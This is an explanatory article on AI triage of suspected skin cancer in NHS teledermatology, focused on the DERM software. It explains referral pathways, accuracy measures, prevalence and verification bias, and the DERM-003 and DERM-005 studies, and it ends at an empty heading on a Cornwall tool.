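# AI triage in teledermatology: safety, referral accuracy and the risks of faster skin cancer pathways

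## How suspected skin cancer is referred and where AI enters

AI triage in teledermatology is the use of software to sort images of suspicious skin lesions by how likely they are to be cancer. In teledermatology without AI, someone photographs the skin and sends the images and notes electronically to a dermatologist, who gives an opinion later, usually without the patient present. With AI triage, software analyses the images first, and its result helps to decide who sees a specialist soon and who leaves the queue. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses a system named DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), from the London company Skin Analytics, which is allowed to discharge patients from the urgent cancer queue without a clinician looking at the image. This is attractive because it could save time, since most people in that queue do not have cancer and dermatologists are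 scarce. The danger is that a patient with cancer is wrongly reassured and discharged.

### The lesions

Skin cancer is the most common cancer in England, with around 215,000 cases a year according to NHS England's *Implementing a timed skin cancer diagnostic pathway* (2022). Three types make up nearly all cases, and the harm from a delay differs between them.

Melanoma grows from the cells that give skin its pigment. It is the rarest of the three, with about 15,000 new cases in England in 2018, and the most dangerous to leave alone, because it can spread to the lymph nodes and internal organs while the mark on the skin is still small. Squamous cell carcinoma (SCC), with about 45,000 cases, starts in the flat cells of the outer skin. It spreads less often than melanoma, but often enough that the two count together as high-risk cancers in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for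 assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). (NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which treatments and tests to use.)

Basal cell carcinoma (BCC) is by far the most common skin cancer, at more than 155,000 cases. It grows into the tissue around it but seldom spreads elsewhere, and its treatment falls outside the NHS rules on cancer waiting times. North Central London ICB's *Urgent Suspected Cancer* instructs GPs, the family doctors who make most referrals, to refer a suspected BCC urgently only if a delay could do real harm, for instance because of the lesion's site or size. Delay is more likely to do harm when a BCC is at the edge of an eyelid than when it is on the back.

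Actinic keratosis is a rough, scaly, pre-cancerous patch on sun-damaged skin. Most patches never become anything worse, and the few that turn into SCC do so over years, so a wait of some weeks rarely matters.

A single figure for "skin cancers found" therefore doesn't show how serious the missed cancers are. A missed BCC usually means a larger operation later, while a missed melanoma can be fatal.

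### From the GP to a result

A GP who suspects melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma (SCC) refers the patient to the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway. The NHS target, called the Faster Diagnosis Standard, is to tell patients within 28 days of referral whether they have cancer. For example, a patient referred on 1 October should know by 29 October.

The hospital first decides how to see the patient. People with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer still tend to go straight to a face-to-face appointment, as everyone once did. Since 2022 the NHS has also had a teledermatology route. Where a hospital offers it, the patient goes to a photography clinic, which may be in a community hospital or a diagnostic centre. A healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer takes one picture showing where the lesion is on the body, close-ups with and without a measuring scale, and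 a dermoscopic image, which is taken through an illuminated magnifying lens that shows structures below the skin's surface. NHS England's *A teledermatology roadmap* treats the dermoscopic image as essential on the urgent pathway, because melanoma and other pigmented lesions cannot be diagnosed accurately from ordinary photographs alone.

In the worked example, a dermatologist reviews the images on 3 October and recognises a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth. The 28-day clock stops on 10 October, when a member of the team tells the patient the diagnosis.

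If the images look worrying, the dermatologist calls the patient in or books surgery directly. A surgeon then removes the lesion or takes a sample (a biopsy), and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. When a dermatologist cannot exclude cancer and decides to have the lesion removed, NHS England stops the clock at that consultation, before the pathology result, so a hospital can meet the standard while the patient does not yet know whether the lesion was cancer.

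More than 650,000 people joined the urgent skin pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them did not get an answer within the 28-day target, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

### Why the queue is long

According to NICE, UK dermatology services receive about 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care. About 60% (roughly 720,000) are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only about 6% of those (roughly 43,000) turn out to be cancer.

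The 6% figure is uncertain. NHS England's 2022 guidance put the share without cancer at around 93% nationally, with a regional range of 81% to 98%. Its teledermatology roadmap says about 8% of urgent referrals end in a diagnosis of melanoma or SCC alone, which is hard to reconcile with a lower figure for all skin cancers. Differences in the years and areas covered, and in how BCC is counted, may explain part of the gap. For a hospital considering a triage tool, the local figure matters more than any of these.

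There is also a shortage of dermatologists. NICE cites a 2021 national review that found 659 consultant dermatologists in England and 159 full-time vacancies. At least ten NHS hospital trusts had no consultant dermatologist. In July 2024 dermatology had a backlog of 441,000 non-urgent appointments, and only 63% fell within the 18-week target. Urgent referrals further delay patients waiting for these appointments, some of whom have painful and disabling inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis.

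NHS England found that about a third of patients with SCC or melanoma come through a route other than urgent referral. Software that sorts urgent referrals does not assess these patients' lesions, and can help them only if it frees enough specialist time to shorten the other queues.

### Where AI can enter

Developers have designed AI tools for three points on this route. The first is before any doctor is involved, when patients use the tool themselves. Skin Analytics (2026) announced one such product in June, DERM Zero, which works from a standard smartphone. The second is the GP surgery, where a device helps the doctor decide whether to refer. DermaSensor, a handheld device that analyses a lesion's optical properties, has a US indication for this use in patients aged 40 and over (Innolitics, *DEN230008*, 2024). The third is after the GP has referred a suspicious lesion, when software sorts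 the hospital's queue.

These stages are not always clearly separate in practice. Most NHS use of DERM comes after referral, but Skin Analytics' *AI skin cancer detection deployed into the Barking & Dagenham community* describes an arrangement in one part of east London where GP practices can book patients into a community diagnostic centre for a DERM check before any hospital referral. The distinction still matters because the mix of lesions changes at each stage. Cancer is rare among the spots that worry people at home and more common among those that have worried a GP, so an accuracy figure from one setting does not carry over to another.

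### How DERM sorts a lesion

Trained staff photograph the lesion using a smartphone with a clip-on dermoscopic lens, and upload the image. According to Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) for version 5.0 of its DERM software, DERM first checks that the image shows skin and is of the expected type, dermoscopic or ordinary. It then rejects images that are too dark or blurred, analyses the rest and returns a suspected diagnosis, normally in under 20 seconds.

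The algorithm does not keep learning from the patients it assesses. It changes only when the company issues a new version, which can differ a lot from the last. Skin Analytics' *DERM Instructions for Use* (August 2025) allowed only dermoscopic images, and NICE assessed the tool with that restriction. Version 5.0 also accepts ordinary photographs, either alongside the dermoscopic image or, where a hospital permits it, on their own.

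DERM analyses only the image, whereas a dermatologist reading the same referral also has the notes. DERM does not use the patient's age, where the lesion is or whether it has changed, even if the referral form records all of this. When a patient has several lesions, it assesses each one separately.

Each lesion receives one of seven classes:

| Class | What it is | Wording of the result |
|---|---|---|
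| Melanoma | Cancer of the pigment cells | Possible melanoma |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | Cancer of the outer skin that can spread | Possible SCC |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Common cancer that rarely spreads | Probable BCC |
| Intraepidermal carcinoma (Bowen's disease) | SCC still confined to the top layer of skin | Probable Bowen's disease |
| Actinic keratosis | Sun-damaged patch, a pre-cancer | Probable actinic keratosis |
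| Atypical naevus | A mole with irregular features | Possible atypical naevus |
| Benign | Ordinary moles, seborrhoeic keratoses, sun spots and other harmless growths | Benign, sometimes with the type |

Many lesions have features of more than one class. DERM has a separate threshold for each condition, and when a lesion exceeds several, DERM reports the most severe condition. Melanoma ranks highest, followed by SCC, BCC and then the less severe conditions. A lesion that exceeds the thresholds for both BCC and melanoma is therefore reported as "possible melanoma". This rule is cautious, but it means some patients receive a more frightening label than their lesion warrants.

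If the lesion is classed as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result, usually by letter, with safety-netting advice on what changes to watch for and when to go back to a doctor. If it is classed as cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do. The hospital, not the company, is responsible for the content of the letter.

### What DERM cannot assess

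The list of exclusions has barely changed since NICE's *Final scope* (2023) set it out. DERM is for adults with a lesion that might be cancer, so children and people with rashes or infections fall outside it. Even in adults, staff should not use it on lesions that are:

- under a nail, in the eye, on a mucosal surface such as the inside of the mouth, on the palm of the hand or on the sole of the foot
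- open or ulcerated
- hidden by hair, a tattoo or a scar
- too large for the camera to capture whole
- already biopsied

DERM does not screen for rare cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma because they are not among its seven classes. The company also advises caution with brown and black skin, because it has evaluated the software mostly on lighter skin. The exclusion of palms and soles also affects these patients. NICE notes that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely than others to have lesions there, and that lesions in those places carry a higher risk of cancer.

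These exclusions made about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway ineligible for DERM, according to company data from NHS sites between April 2020 and November 2023 reported by NICE. Skin Analytics' figures for 2025 are much lower because they cover only lesions that staff had already sent for assessment, after setting aside those they knew to be unsuitable. Of 117,824 lesions sent to DERM, staff could not capture a dermoscopic image for 1.0%, a further 0.7% failed the image checks, and technical faults stopped 0.2%. Patients whose images fail go to a clinician automatically.

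The software checks image type, light and focus, but none of the three steps tests whether a mole is on the sole of a foot or has had a biopsy. The staff member using the phone therefore has to know the list, apply it and photograph the right lesion.

### Autonomous use and the second read

A human looks at every lesion that DERM flags as cancer or pre-cancer, but a hospital can handle the lesions it classifies as benign in two ways. In autonomous use, the patient is discharged from the urgent pathway without a clinician looking at the image. With a second read, a clinician reviews the images remotely and may overrule DERM before anyone tells the patient the result. The second reader can be an NHS dermatologist or one whom Skin Analytics supplies for an extra fee.

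A second read gives patients whose cancer the software missed another chance of diagnosis, but it uses some of the specialist time that the software was meant to save. NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and moving to autonomous use once they trust their own set-up, but to keep the second read throughout for patients with black or brown skin. It also wants patients to give informed consent before DERM analyses their images. Even in autonomous use, the manufacturer's instructions assign responsibility for decisions about patients to a named role in the organisation, the "Pathway Responsible Owner".

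### The basic measures

A triage test can label a cancer harmless (a false negative) or flag a harmless lesion as possible cancer (a false positive). Advertisements and news reports often confuse the four percentages used to describe how common these errors are.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the test flags. Skin Analytics sets DERM's standard thresholds to reach a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma and SCC, and 90% for BCC, Bowen's disease and actinic keratosis. The software can therefore miss up to one melanoma in twenty and still meet its target.

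Specificity is the share of non-cancers that the test clears. Lowering the threshold for suspicion raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test catches more cancers and also flags more harmless moles. Specificity also depends on the kind of image. In the company's unpublished data, version 5.0 correctly cleared 78% of benign lesions when it had both dermoscopic and ordinary photographs, but 51% with ordinary photographs alone.

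Positive predictive value (PPV) is the proportion of flagged lesions that are truly cancer. It can also be calculated for a single type of lesion, and DERM uses this to word its results. A label includes "probable" if more than 30% of lesions with that label prove to be the condition named. It includes "possible" if fewer do, so most people whose result reads "possible melanoma" do not have melanoma.

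Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared lesions that are not cancer, and it depends heavily on how common cancer is in the group tested. If 6 in every 100 lesions are cancer, a test that cleared every lesion without examining any would have an NPV of 94%. Skin Analytics advertises that DERM can rule out cancer with 99.8% accuracy. This figure appears to be an NPV, so the baseline for comparison would be 94% rather than zero.

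All four measures depend on a reference standard, which is the diagnosis researchers treat as correct. For a removed lesion, this is the pathologist's report. But doctors do not remove every harmless-looking mole, so for many benign lesions the reference standard is a dermatologist's opinion, which can be wrong.

### The scale of use in late 2026

DERM has been in use in the UK since 2020. In May 2025, NICE recommended it for three years, on condition that hospitals and the company gather more evidence, and use has grown since. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Supporting faster diagnosis in dermatology through AI* reports that five of the region's six acute hospital trusts were using DERM by April 2026, and that the region had over 45,000 urgent referrals to the pathway between April 2025 and March 2026.

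The largest step came in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reported that all 18 NHS trusts in the South East would start using DERM from that autumn, under a three-year programme covering another 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts in England already had it. Skin Analytics called the rollout the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history, and its modelling suggests the region could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals early.

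Skin Analytics says over 250,000 patients have gone through its system so far, with more than 25,000 cancers among them, figures Stanciuc also reported. The cancer total doesn't show how many of those cancers doctors found sooner because of the system. In the NHS pathway, a GP has normally referred the patient as a suspected cancer before DERM analyses the image, so a dermatologist would have examined most of these lesions anyway.

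## What error rates mean for patients

Sensitivity and specificity describe a test, but a hospital has to plan for numbers of patients. Suppose staff photograph 10,000 lesions that are eligible for DERM, and 6% of them (600) are cancer, the share NICE gives for urgent referrals. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, a report written for NICE, put DERM's sensitivity for any skin cancer at 96.1% and its specificity at 65.4%. Those rates produce the following results:

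| | Cancer | Not cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 577 | 3,252 | 3,829 |
| Cleared | 23 | 6,148 | 6,171 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The columns give sensitivity (577 of 600 cancers flagged) and specificity (6,148 of 9,400 non-cancers cleared). The rows give the predictive values, which matter more to a patient who already has a result. Of the 3,829 flagged lesions, 577 are cancer, a positive predictive value of about 15%. Of the 6,171 cleared lesions, 6,148 are not cancer, a negative predictive value of about 99.6%. A patient's risk of cancer is about 1 in 17 before the test, 1 in 7 after a flag and 1 in 270 after a clear result.

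The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 95.4% to 96.8%, which corresponds to 19 to 28 missed cancers. This range accounts for chance but not for flaws in data collection.

Dermatologists miss cancers too. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, cite an estimate that teledermatology without AI has a sensitivity of 94.9%. At that rate, dermatologists would miss 31 cancers out of 600, compared with 23 for DERM. The two figures come from different patients, so they do not show that DERM is safer.

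AI triage saves specialist time. In the costings in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024) assumed that a dermatologist takes ten minutes to review a lesion remotely. At that rate, reviewing all 10,000 lesions would take about 1,670 hours, and reviewing only the flagged ones would take about 640.

### How the share of cancers changes the result

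The predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of lesions in the group that are cancer. If *p* is the prevalence, then:

NPV = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

PPV = sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The next table keeps the same test and the same 10,000 lesions, and changes only the prevalence.

| | 1% cancer | 6% cancer | 12.6% cancer |
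|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 96 | 577 | 1,211 |
| Cancers missed | 4 | 23 | 49 |
| Non-cancers flagged | 3,425 | 3,252 | 3,024 |
| Non-cancers cleared | 6,475 | 6,148 | 5,716 |
| PPV | 2.7% | 15.1% | 28.6% |
| NPV | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| NPV if everyone is discharged untested | 99.0% | 94.0% | 87.4% |

A prevalence of 1% might apply to a less selected group, such as people who check a mole before any doctor has seen it. At that prevalence, the test would produce about 36 false alarms for each cancer it finds, compared with fewer than 6 at a prevalence of 6%. The NPV would be higher because fewer people in the group have cancer, even though the software is no better at recognising it.

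The table includes a 12.6% column because 6% is probably too low for this calculation. The 96.1% sensitivity covers BCC, but the usual cancer rates for urgent referrals seem to leave it out. The evidence comes from a dispute over *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), an early record of DERM in use at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. In a commentary under the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) counted 1,833 cancers among the 14,500 referrals, or 12.6%, and more than half were BCC. Thomas and colleagues replied with a national rate of 6.5% to 8.5%, but for melanoma, SCC and rare cancers only.

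Including BCC roughly doubles the number of missed cancers, to 49. In the data Walton and colleagues analysed, about 18% of lesions needed a referral for cancer or Bowen's disease. They estimated that autonomous use would wrongly discharge about 80 in every 10,000, most of them with BCC.

### Why a high NPV can mislead

If 6% of 10,000 lesions were cancers, tossing a coin for each lesion would clear about 4,700 harmless lesions and 300 cancers. That is a negative predictive value (NPV) of 94%, the same as for discharging everyone. At this prevalence, an NPV should therefore be judged by how far it exceeds 94%.

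NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) used NPV as its safety standard. It estimated that dermatologists rule out melanoma face to face with an NPV of 98.9%, proposed a benchmark of 99% for AI, and put DERM at 99.8%. Skin Analytics advertises the same 99.8% for ruling out cancer, but NHS England's figure covers only melanoma, which is rarer, so a larger share of patients are free of it before any test.

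In the Birmingham and West Suffolk data, 249 of 8,571 lesions (2.9%) were melanoma. Among 10,000 such lesions there would be 290 melanomas, and discharging everyone would give an NPV of 97.1%. A test that cleared 65.4% of the lesions that were not melanoma could miss 64 of the 290 melanomas (22%) and still meet the 99% NPV benchmark. At an NPV of 99.8% it would miss about 13, so the 0.8-point difference amounts to about 51 missed melanomas.

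Software can also miss cancers in real patients and still have a high NPV. Marsden and colleagues tested DERM on 789 lesions, 67 of which were cancer. At one setting, the software missed 6 of the 67, about one in eleven, and its NPV was 99.0%.

### Choosing the threshold

AI triage software scores each lesion on how strongly it resembles a cancer. Cancers tend to score high and harmless lesions low, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. A test can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every lesion, but then it doesn't reduce anyone's workload.

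Marsden and colleagues ran one version of DERM at two settings on the same lesions. At the stricter setting, it found 61 of the 67 cancers and correctly cleared 601 of the 722 other lesions. At the more cautious setting, it found 62 cancers and cleared 577 other lesions, so it caught one more cancer but raised 24 more false alarms. A difference of one cancer is too small to estimate this trade-off reliably, but if the same rates held for 10,000 lesions at 6% prevalence, the more cautious setting would find about 9 more cancers and raise about 310 more false alarms.

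Whether false alarms are worth accepting depends on what happens after the software flags a lesion. In the NHS pathway, a dermatologist looks at the images again, so a false alarm takes some minutes of specialist time and makes the patient wait longer. If a flag led directly to surgery, a false alarm would leave the patient with a scar. If a GP used the software to decide on referrals, each false alarm could add a patient to the urgent queue.

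Improving both error rates at once takes a better algorithm or better images, because moving the threshold can improve only one of them. When Skin Analytics replaced one version of DERM with another in Birmingham in 2022, specificity for cancer rose from 45.0% to 64.8% and reported sensitivity rose from 96.0% to 98.9%.

### Which cancers the test misses

Overall sensitivity counts a missed BCC the same as a missed melanoma. Walton and colleagues put five-year survival at almost 100% for stage 1 melanoma and 30% for stage 4, whereas death from BCC is exceptionally rare. The table below compares two imaginary tests on the mix of cancers in the Birmingham and West Suffolk data. Test A just meets DERM's sensitivity targets of 95% for melanoma and SCC and 90% for BCC. Test B detects more BCCs and fewer melanomas.

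| | Present in 10,000 lesions | Missed by test A | Missed by test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 290 | 15 | 58 |
| SCC | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| BCC | 720 | 72 | 29 |
| Total | 1,310 | 102 | 102 |

Both tests have an overall sensitivity of 92%, but test B misses almost four times as many melanomas. Because BCC is so common, it dominates any combined figure. (DERM's targets are minimums. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports a sensitivity of 98% for BCC.)

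Missed basal cell carcinomas (BCCs) also matter, because an untreated BCC can destroy skin and bone. In an economic model submitted to NICE, Skin Analytics assumed that missing a BCC had no consequences, while treating one cost money and sometimes left a scar. Walton and colleagues objected that a test would therefore score better in the model if it missed BCCs.

Results also depend on what the researchers count as a positive. In Thomas and colleagues' Birmingham analysis of the newer version of DERM, sensitivity was 100% and PPV 10.7% when only melanoma counted, and 98.9% and 17.4% when any cancer counted. When every lesion that needed a referral counted, including pre-cancers and atypical naevi, sensitivity fell to 87.4% and PPV rose to 58.3%. The two cancers missed in the any-cancer analysis were both BCCs that DERM had labelled as Bowen's disease. Since that label also sends a patient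 to a dermatologist, neither patient would have been discharged. Some of the 23 missed cancers in the first example might be referred in the same way, and fewer than 6,171 lesions would leave the queue.

### When the mix of lesions changes

Sensitivity and specificity vary between clinics, because some lesions are harder to classify than others and the proportion of hard ones differs from clinic to clinic. Researchers call this the spectrum effect. The prevalence table does not account for it, since it keeps both figures fixed as cancer becomes rarer.

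DERM's specificity depends on how many of the non-cancerous lesions it assesses are atypical naevi. In the Birmingham data, the newer version correctly cleared 73.4% of benign lesions, a group that did not include atypical naevi. Anderson and colleagues calculated that it classed only 78 of 193 atypical naevi, or 40.4%, as non-malignant. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 non-cancerous lesions were atypical naevi, DERM would clear 701 of the 1,000, a specificity of 70%. If 500 were, as might happen in a clinic for people with many odd-looking moles, it would clear 569, or 57%. Thomas and colleagues replied that atypical naevi are a grey area even for pathologists, and that both hospitals had chosen to keep them on the urgent pathway.

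Sensitivity can change in the same way. Suppose a test finds 99% of thick melanomas and 85% of thin ones. Its sensitivity would be 92% in a study with equal numbers of each, but about 88% in a clinic where four out of five melanomas are thin.

Excluding difficult lesions has a similar effect. Walton and colleagues found that the DERM studies that reported exclusions left out between 15.6% and 27.4% of participants, and judged that this probably made the software's results look better. Thomas and colleagues argue that leaving out lesions the device is not intended for is not bias. That is reasonable if the figures are applied only to eligible lesions, but they then cannot be applied to all referred lesions. If a quarter of referred lesions are ineligible, 10,000 eligible lesions come from about 13,300 referred ones, and the test clears 62% of the eligible lesions but only 46% of all those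 referred.

### When not every lesion is checked

A study can only count the missed cancers that someone later finds. Doctors usually biopsy only suspicious lesions, so studies can undercount missed cancers. This distortion is called verification bias.

One form of verification bias arises when researchers count only patients who had a biopsy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of an imaginary screening programme for 500 people. Of 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have the disease. Among the biopsied patients, sensitivity is 91% (50 of 55) and specificity is 58% (35 of 60). If the disease is equally common in people with the same scan result who had no biopsy, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with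 normal scans have it, so the true sensitivity is 57% and specificity 91%. Doctors tend to choose the more worrying cases for biopsy, so the real error would probably be smaller, but in the same direction. A study of AI triage in Salford, in north-west England, counted only biopsied lesions.

A study can also overestimate sensitivity if nobody checks the patients the test cleared. In the first example, DERM missed 23 cancers. If only 3 of those patients return during the study, the hospital records 577 cancers found and 3 missed, and calculates a sensitivity of 99.5%. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, Thomas and colleagues counted a cancer as missed by the service if the patient came back with it within six months. They found no such cases and reported a sensitivity of 100% for the whole service. Six months is short for a slow-growing BCC, and some patients may go to another hospital.

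In that service a dermatologist also reviewed every lesion that DERM had cleared, but a cancer that the software classifies as harmless may look harmless to a dermatologist too. If the dermatologist recognised only half of the 23 cancers that DERM missed, the recorded sensitivity would be about 98%, higher than the true 96.1%. Biopsying every lesion would find the remaining cancers, but it would be unethical to do this to thousands of people who almost certainly have nothing wrong.

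Late results can also distort the figures. Anderson and colleagues found that the share of Birmingham patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% between the two phases of data collection, and suspected that many biopsy results had not yet arrived. Thomas and colleagues accepted that this might have affected the accuracy figures for the second phase, and that more missed cancers might emerge. The direction of the error depends on which patients' results arrive first. If 90% of the results for flagged cancers were in but only half of those for missed cancers, a true sensitivity of 96.1% would appear to be 97.8%.

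### Counting lesions and counting patients

DERM assesses individual lesions, and some patients have more than one. Marsden and colleagues, for example, recruited 688 people with 867 lesions. In the NHS pathway, hospitals can discharge a patient only if DERM classes every one of that patient's lesions as benign.

Because patients are discharged only if DERM clears every lesion, those with several lesions are less likely to be discharged than the specificity suggests. At a specificity of 65.4%, a person with one harmless lesion has a 65% chance of being cleared. If the errors are independent, the chance falls to 43% with two harmless lesions and 28% with three. The same rule helps someone with one cancer and one harmless lesion. DERM misses the cancer 3.9% of the time, but in about a third of those cases it wrongly flags the harmless lesion, so the patient still sees a dermatologist. This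 lowers the chance of wrongful discharge to about 2.6%.

Counting lesions and counting patients can give very different pictures of the same service. The newer version of DERM cleared 73.4% of benign lesions in Birmingham, but only 1,486 of the 4,800 patients referred there in that period (31%) became eligible for discharge. Many of the others had a lesion that DERM could not assess or did not class as benign.

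### Questions to ask of an accuracy figure

- Is it a sensitivity, a specificity or a predictive value? If it is an NPV, what would it have been had everyone been discharged?
- How many cancers did the study include, and how many did the test miss?
- How many of the missed cancers were melanomas?
- Did a positive result mean melanoma, any cancer or any lesion needing referral?
- Who had already selected the patients, and which lesions did staff exclude?
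- How did the researchers check the lesions that the test cleared, and for how long did they follow the patients?
- How many diagnoses were still outstanding?
- Does the figure count lesions or patients?
- Which version of the software produced it, and at what threshold?

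## Accuracy studies after referral: AI and dermatologists on the same lesions

The sensitivities of 96.1% for DERM and 94.9% for teledermatology without AI come from different groups of patients, and one group may have had lesions that were easier to diagnose. A paired study avoids this problem because the software and a doctor assess the same lesions.

In a prospective paired study, researchers recruit patients as they arrive, before anyone knows which lesions are cancer. A doctor assesses each lesion and records a diagnosis or a plan, and a member of staff photographs the lesion for the software. The doctor doesn't see the software's result, and the patient receives the usual care. Once the final diagnoses are available, the researchers compare both answers with the reference standard.

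When software and a dermatologist assess the same lesions, only the lesions on which they disagree show which is better. Suppose a study includes 100 cancers. Both find 92, the software alone finds 3, the dermatologist alone finds 2, and both miss 3. Their sensitivities are 95% and 94%, and the difference comes from the five cancers that only one of them found. A study can therefore recruit hundreds of patients and still not show which misses fewer cancers.

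### DERM-003: patients in dermatology clinics

*Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of DERM-003, a study of patients recruited at dermatology clinics in four NHS trusts between June 2020 and February 2022. The researchers analysed 585 lesions from 544 patients. They included only lesions that a dermatologist had judged suspicious, and 259 of the 585 (44%) were cancer, most of them BCC. Staff photographed the lesions with three phones and the same type of clip-on lens. After recruitment ended, the researchers ran version 3 of DERM on the images.

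| | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, face to face | 93.8% | 77.4% |
| DERM, iPhone 6S | 95.7% | 41.6% |
| DERM, iPhone 11 | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| DERM, Samsung Galaxy S10 | 94.9% | 54.5% |

DERM flagged slightly more of the cancers than the clinicians did, but it also raised far more false alarms. On the iPhone 11 images, it flagged about 176 of 320 lesions that were not cancer, while the clinicians suspected cancer in about 73 of 323 such lesions.

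The clinicians' sensitivity of 93.8% understates how safe they were, because it is based on the diagnosis they wrote down, not on what they did next. If a clinician wrote "actinic keratosis" but took a biopsy to be sure, and the pathologist found cancer, the clinician is counted as having missed it. Marsden and colleagues note that the clinicians' decisions to biopsy gave them a sensitivity of 100%. But that figure is too high, because the study could not detect a cancer in a lesion that a clinician had wrongly judged harmless and left alone.

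For 188 of the 585 lesions there was no pathology report, so a single clinician's diagnosis was used as the correct answer. On these lesions the clinician was right by definition and DERM was wrong whenever it disagreed, which inflated the clinicians' specificity. About 166 of the roughly 250 lesions they correctly cleared had no biopsy. On the non-cancers that a pathologist did examine, their specificity works out at a little over 50%. DERM's specificity was also lower on biopsied lesions, at 28% for BCC with the iPhone 6S. Counting only biopsied lesions reduces the clinicians' lead in specificity from about 36 percentage points to about 25.

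DERM-003 also missed both of its main targets, which were an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) above 0.9 for SCC and for BCC. The AUROC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen cancer of that type higher than a randomly chosen lesion of another type, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Based on laboratory tests, the researchers had expected 0.98. On biopsied lesions, DERM's AUROC was between 0.849 and 0.889 for SCC and between 0.872 and 0.896 for BCC, depending on the phone.

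The clinicians scored 0.740 for SCC, clearly below DERM, but the comparison was unfair to them. DERM gave each lesion a separate score for SCC, while the clinicians rated how likely it was to be any skin cancer. A clinician who correctly rated a BCC as "highly likely" to be cancer lost marks in the SCC analysis, where a BCC counted as a wrong answer.

Some of these clinicians were not dermatologists. Consultants assessed 439 of the 585 lesions, trainee specialists assessed 18, and foundation doctors, who are newly qualified, assessed 54. A mixed group that included GPs with a special interest assessed the other 74.

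DERM gave the same label to images of a lesion from the two iPhones only 73% of the time, and about 60% of the time when one image came from the Samsung. The scores may have differed only slightly, but a small difference can move a lesion across a threshold. A hospital that changes its phones may therefore get different results, which is why Skin Analytics approves particular combinations of phone and lens.

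### DERM-005: patients referred for teledermatology

NHS hospitals mostly use DERM on lesions that no dermatologist has seen yet, and DERM-005 is closer to that situation. Marsden and colleagues recruited patients GPs had referred to the teledermatology service at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London between February 2020 and August 2021. The main analysis covered 622 patients with 789 lesions, of which 67 (8.5%) were cancer.

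The dermatologists had pictures from a medical photographer, the GP's letter and the patient's history, while the DERM software had one dermoscopic image, which a healthcare assistant took with an iPhone in about a minute. The study therefore compared two ways of running a service, and the one using DERM was cheaper.

| | Cancers flagged (of 67) | Non-cancers cleared (of 722) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, reviewing remotely | 65 (97.0%) | 519 (71.9%) |
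| DERM, main study setting | 61 (91.0%) | 601 (83.2%) |
| DERM, live-service setting | 63 (94.0%) | 529 (73.3%) |

The researchers wanted to show that DERM could clear more harmless lesions than dermatologists while finding as many cancers. They estimated from earlier literature that dermatologists would find 91.46% of cancers, and they set DERM's thresholds to match. DERM cleared significantly more harmless lesions, but the dermatologists found 97.0% of the cancers, so the two were not equally sensitive.

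After the study, the researchers reran the analysis with the more cautious thresholds that NHS services were using at the time. DERM found two more cancers, and its lead in specificity fell from 11.3 percentage points to 1.4. Most of that lead had come from where the researchers set the threshold. The NHS thresholds were not tuned to these patients, but the comparison is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

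The errors also had different consequences. At the live-service setting, DERM labelled four BCCs as benign, and in autonomous use those patients would leave the urgent pathway. The two cancers counted as the dermatologists' errors appear to be BCCs that they sent to routine appointments, where a dermatologist would still have seen them. Both did well on the eight melanomas. The dermatologists referred all eight, although they mistook one for a damaged blood-vessel growth. DERM classed that lesion as benign at the main study setting and as melanoma at the live-service setting.

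A lesion counted as flagged by the dermatologists if they sent it for biopsy or an urgent appointment. It counted as flagged by DERM only if DERM labelled it as cancer, although in the NHS a pre-cancer label also leads to a dermatologist's review. At the live-service setting, DERM labelled 256 lesions as cancer, fewer than the 268 the dermatologists flagged. With pre-cancer labels included, as in the NHS, DERM would have flagged 300.

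However, the reference standard may have biased the comparison against DERM. Pathologists examined only 240 of the 789 lesions. At the live-service setting, DERM flagged 35 lesions that the dermatologists had discharged. Nobody followed these up, and all 35 counted as false alarms. If two of them were cancers, DERM and the dermatologists would each have found 65 of 69 cancers, a sensitivity of 94.2%.

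### DermDx: a newer tool tested in Cornwall

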